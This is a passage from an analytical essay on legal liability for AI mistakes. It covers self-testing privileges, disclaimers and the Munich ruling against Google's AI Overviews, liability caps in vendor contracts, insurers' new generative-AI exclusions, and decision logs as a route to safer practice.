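Legislators have tried to protect some kinds of self-examination. Under a 2005 US statute, hospitals can report errors to approved patient safety organisations, and malpractice claimants generally cannot obtain those reports. Patients can still obtain their own medical records. A hospital could use this system to study its triage model's mistakes.

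US credit law offers a narrower protection. A lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results from applicants and regulators if it corrects any likely violations it finds. But the test must produce information that the lender couldn't get from its existing loan files, for example by sending people to its branches to pose as borrowers. The protection therefore doesn't cover the most obvious way to check a credit model for bias, which is to analyse its past decisions.

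A Texas AI statute in force since January 2026 gives firms a defence if they discover a violation through their own testing and meet certain other conditions. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the statute, so the defence does not help a firm against an injured person's tort claim. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed protecting outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith. That would produce more evidence about dangerous models, but it would not ease a company's fear that its own reports could be used against it.

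Any such protection may hide a report that is the only proof an injured person could have found. The credit rule deals with this better than a blanket privilege would, because a lender loses the protection if it finds a problem and doesn't fix it.

### Telling users to check for themselves

A disclaimer costs almost nothing and leaves the AI's error rate unchanged. It might make users more careful, but the firm benefits from it mainly as a defence. In 2026 a German court decided how far a similar defence would protect Google.

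Google's search engine shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary links. In January, a search for a Munich publisher and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began "Yes", attributed dubious business practices to the company and linked it to unrelated firms. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the first source cited in the overview was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publisher.

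In May, LG München I (2026), a regional court, ordered Google to stop making most of the contested claims about the publisher and a related company or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law makes an ordinary search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. But the court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it evaluated the results in its own words and made claims found in none of the linked pages.

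Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement does not become lawful because readers could disprove it with further research. German press law already applies this rule where people read only the front page of a newspaper. The overview made sense by itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to verify every answer.

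Because the court remarked on the missing warning, Google could add a prominent one and argue that the case would now come out differently. The court's other reasons make that doubtful, because the overview would still be Google's own statement. A warning strong enough to stop people believing the overviews would also remove most of the reason to offer them.

The publishers sought an injunction, which did not require them to prove fault, so the ruling does not settle whether Google would owe damages. It is also not final, and Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. Days later, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and unfair competition case. It held that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites, Grunecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German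 courts converging on liability and notes that a related case from Hamm can go to the Federal Court of Justice. The Berlin ruling suggests that the courts have converged less than Vetrugno thinks.

A US court has given disclaimers more weight. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement accusation against a radio host. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because the company had warned that ChatGPT can be wrong. But the journalist who received the false answer did not believe it, so the case gives little guidance about a user who did.

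Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that a company should be liable for its AI's actions as it would be for an employee's, because otherwise it could save money and escape liability by replacing people with machines. He cites Air Canada, which called its chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" after it promised a passenger a discount. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024. The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have double-checked.

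Schneier also estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on five trillion searches a year and an error rate of 10 percent. This assumes that every search produces an overview, so the real number must be lower, but it is still far too many for people to review before publication. The Munich court suggested a more practical check: comparing the overview with the pages it cites. Google would need a record of its sources to do this, but would not need to understand how its model works. Google had not made this comparison even after the publishers complained. By the time of the judgment, though, the same search produced an overview that told readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm.

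### Making the customer pay

A contract can move a loss between firms more reliably than it can remove a victim's rights. The heart patient never agreed to the hospital's software licence, so a liability cap in that licence does not limit what she can recover from the developer. English law does not let a business exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, and under the EU's new product liability directive a manufacturer cannot contract out of liability to the injured person.

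The cap does limit what the hospital can recover from the developer after paying her. Such caps are common. In data published by Stanford's CodeX centre in 2025, the contract-rating company TermScout found that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38 percent capped the customer's. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 limited its liability to the greater of $100 and the user's payments over the previous 12 months.

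Liability caps can prevent a worthwhile repair, as an invented example shows. A flaw in a triage model costs ten hospitals $500,000 each in claims, or $5 million in total, and the developer could fix it for $1 million. Each licence caps the developer's liability at the annual fee of $50,000. If the patients sue only the hospitals, the developer owes at most $500,000 in total, so it saves money by not fixing the flaw. Even if the developer pays the maximum, each hospital loses $450,000, but that is less than the cost of the repair, so no hospital would pay for it alone. The hospitals would gain by splitting the cost, but they would first have to discover that they share the problem.

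Risk transfer is less harmful when the customer can judge what it is buying. A hospital that expects to bear the losses should offer less for a dangerous model or insist on a higher cap on the vendor's liability, but it can do this only if it knows how dangerous the model is. It would learn more from test results than from a promise of explainability, and an interpretable model would let its own staff look for faults before it signs.

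Customers who use AI agents have even less ability to judge the risk. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is working with OpenAI on agents that shop for people, will take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want. US rules limit consumers' losses from unauthorised debit payments. But someone who hands her card to another person generally has to pay for what that person buys until she tells the bank to stop allowing it. If a bank can treat an agent the same way, the customer bears the loss from the agent's mistakes, although she cannot retrain it or read its code. A rule requiring her to confirm each purchase would give her some real control but remove much of the convenience.

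### What insurers exclude, and what they ask for

Insurance moves the loss again, this time to a company that has a business reason to measure risk. But for years, most insurers did not distinguish AI from other risks. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because they did not mention it, an arrangement known as "silent AI".

In January 2026, ISO, the Verisk business that drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

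| Exclusion | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Insurers have reason to worry about AI inspectors. Lyons points out that a careless human inspector might pass one bad part, but a badly calibrated AI inspector can pass thousands and produce thousands of identical claims at once. Insurers also have few past losses from which to calculate a premium.

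W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use these exclusions or their own versions by April, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). By the middle of the year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of such exclusions in 49 states. Rosanes's headline may go too far, because a filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show how many customers' policies contain it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed in July, said nobody would know how widely insurers used the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

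Firms that lose this cover may find it hard to replace. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported in August that no "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer) filled the gap. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

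The exclusions could either improve or reduce safety. A wealthy company without cover has to pay for its own mistakes, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent them. A small company with $200,000 in assets can lose at most that much on a $1 million claim, and the victim goes without the rest. The exclusions also depend on whether generative AI contributed to the harm, not on how well anyone supervised it, so an employer that carefully reviews every output can lose its cover just as one that reviews none can.

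Rosanes describes an example from a white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, which sells AI for investigating workplace accidents and so has an interest in the subject. An employer uses AI to investigate accidents, and a faulty output contributes to a later injury. The insurer might refuse to pay, even though the employer adopted the AI to make work safer. For the heart patient's hospital, the wording of its malpractice policy would probably matter more, because general liability policies often exclude professional services.

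Insurers are paying attention to human oversight when they consider covering AI. *California’s new AI restrictions raise fresh questions for EPLI* (Snape, 2026) lists it among the subjects moving up underwriters' agenda for employers' cover, along with vendor contracts and possible exclusions. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that transactions by autonomous agents could lead to different underwriting and prices as human safeguards become less effective. These reports concern what insurers may do, and neither establishes that insurers generally make real human review a condition of cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that in September there was still no clear market standard for covering AI at all.

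Some specialist insurers do test AI systems. Armilla, which began selling cover backed by Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it and can pay for losses if the model later performs well below the assessed level. This rewards firms for measuring and maintaining accuracy, but an opaque model can still qualify for cover.

Cyber insurance suggests that insurers could do more. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many cyber insurers refused to cover firms that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. But they often relied on the customer's word. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a policy, alleging that the customer had overstated its use of this protection. An AI insurer that only asked "Does a human review the output?" would get a truthful "yes" from many firms with nominal reviewers. It would learn much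 more by asking what share of planted errors the reviewers caught.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four policies to strengthen the US market for AI insurance. Allen mainly worries that a lack of coverage will slow the use of AI. More insurance would also help compensate victims, but it would improve human review only if insurers checked that review and set premiums accordingly.

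### When a record does more than protect the firm

The best argument for documentation is that nobody can correct an error they cannot trace. A hospital that never recorded its triage scores could not discover that the model underestimated how urgently women with jaw pain needed care. An engineer might find this error in a log even if the hospital kept the log because a lawyer demanded it.

Whether liability produces more than paperwork depends on what the log contains. A form stating "I exercised independent judgement" reads the same whether the doctor examined the patient or only glanced at the screen. A more useful log would record the doctor's own assessment before she saw the model's score, then the score, her decision and what happened to the patient. Suppose the log shows that doctors overruled 200 low scores in a year and that 120 of those patients needed urgent care, including 45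 women with jaw pain or nausea. The hospital could then order a heart test for every woman with those symptoms, without waiting for the developer to explain the model. If the hospital did nothing, the log would be strong evidence against it.

Documentation does more than help a firm defend itself when it can reveal a mistake and someone with the power to change the system acts on it. A firm that keeps such records also accepts some legal risk, so they are better evidence of good intentions than a file that could only help its defence.

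Anaesthesia is a good precedent for liability leading to safer practice. In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. Many of the patients had suffered brain damage or died because they were not getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed in time. Reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries they studied. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and devices that measure patients' oxygen and breathing became routine. Better technology and training also made anaesthesia safer in those years, so the claim files account for only part of the improvement. But the files, which lawyers and insurers had compiled to argue about money, helped doctors see which injuries they could prevent. They were useful because they described what had happened to each patient and because the society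 had the authority to change practice across the profession.
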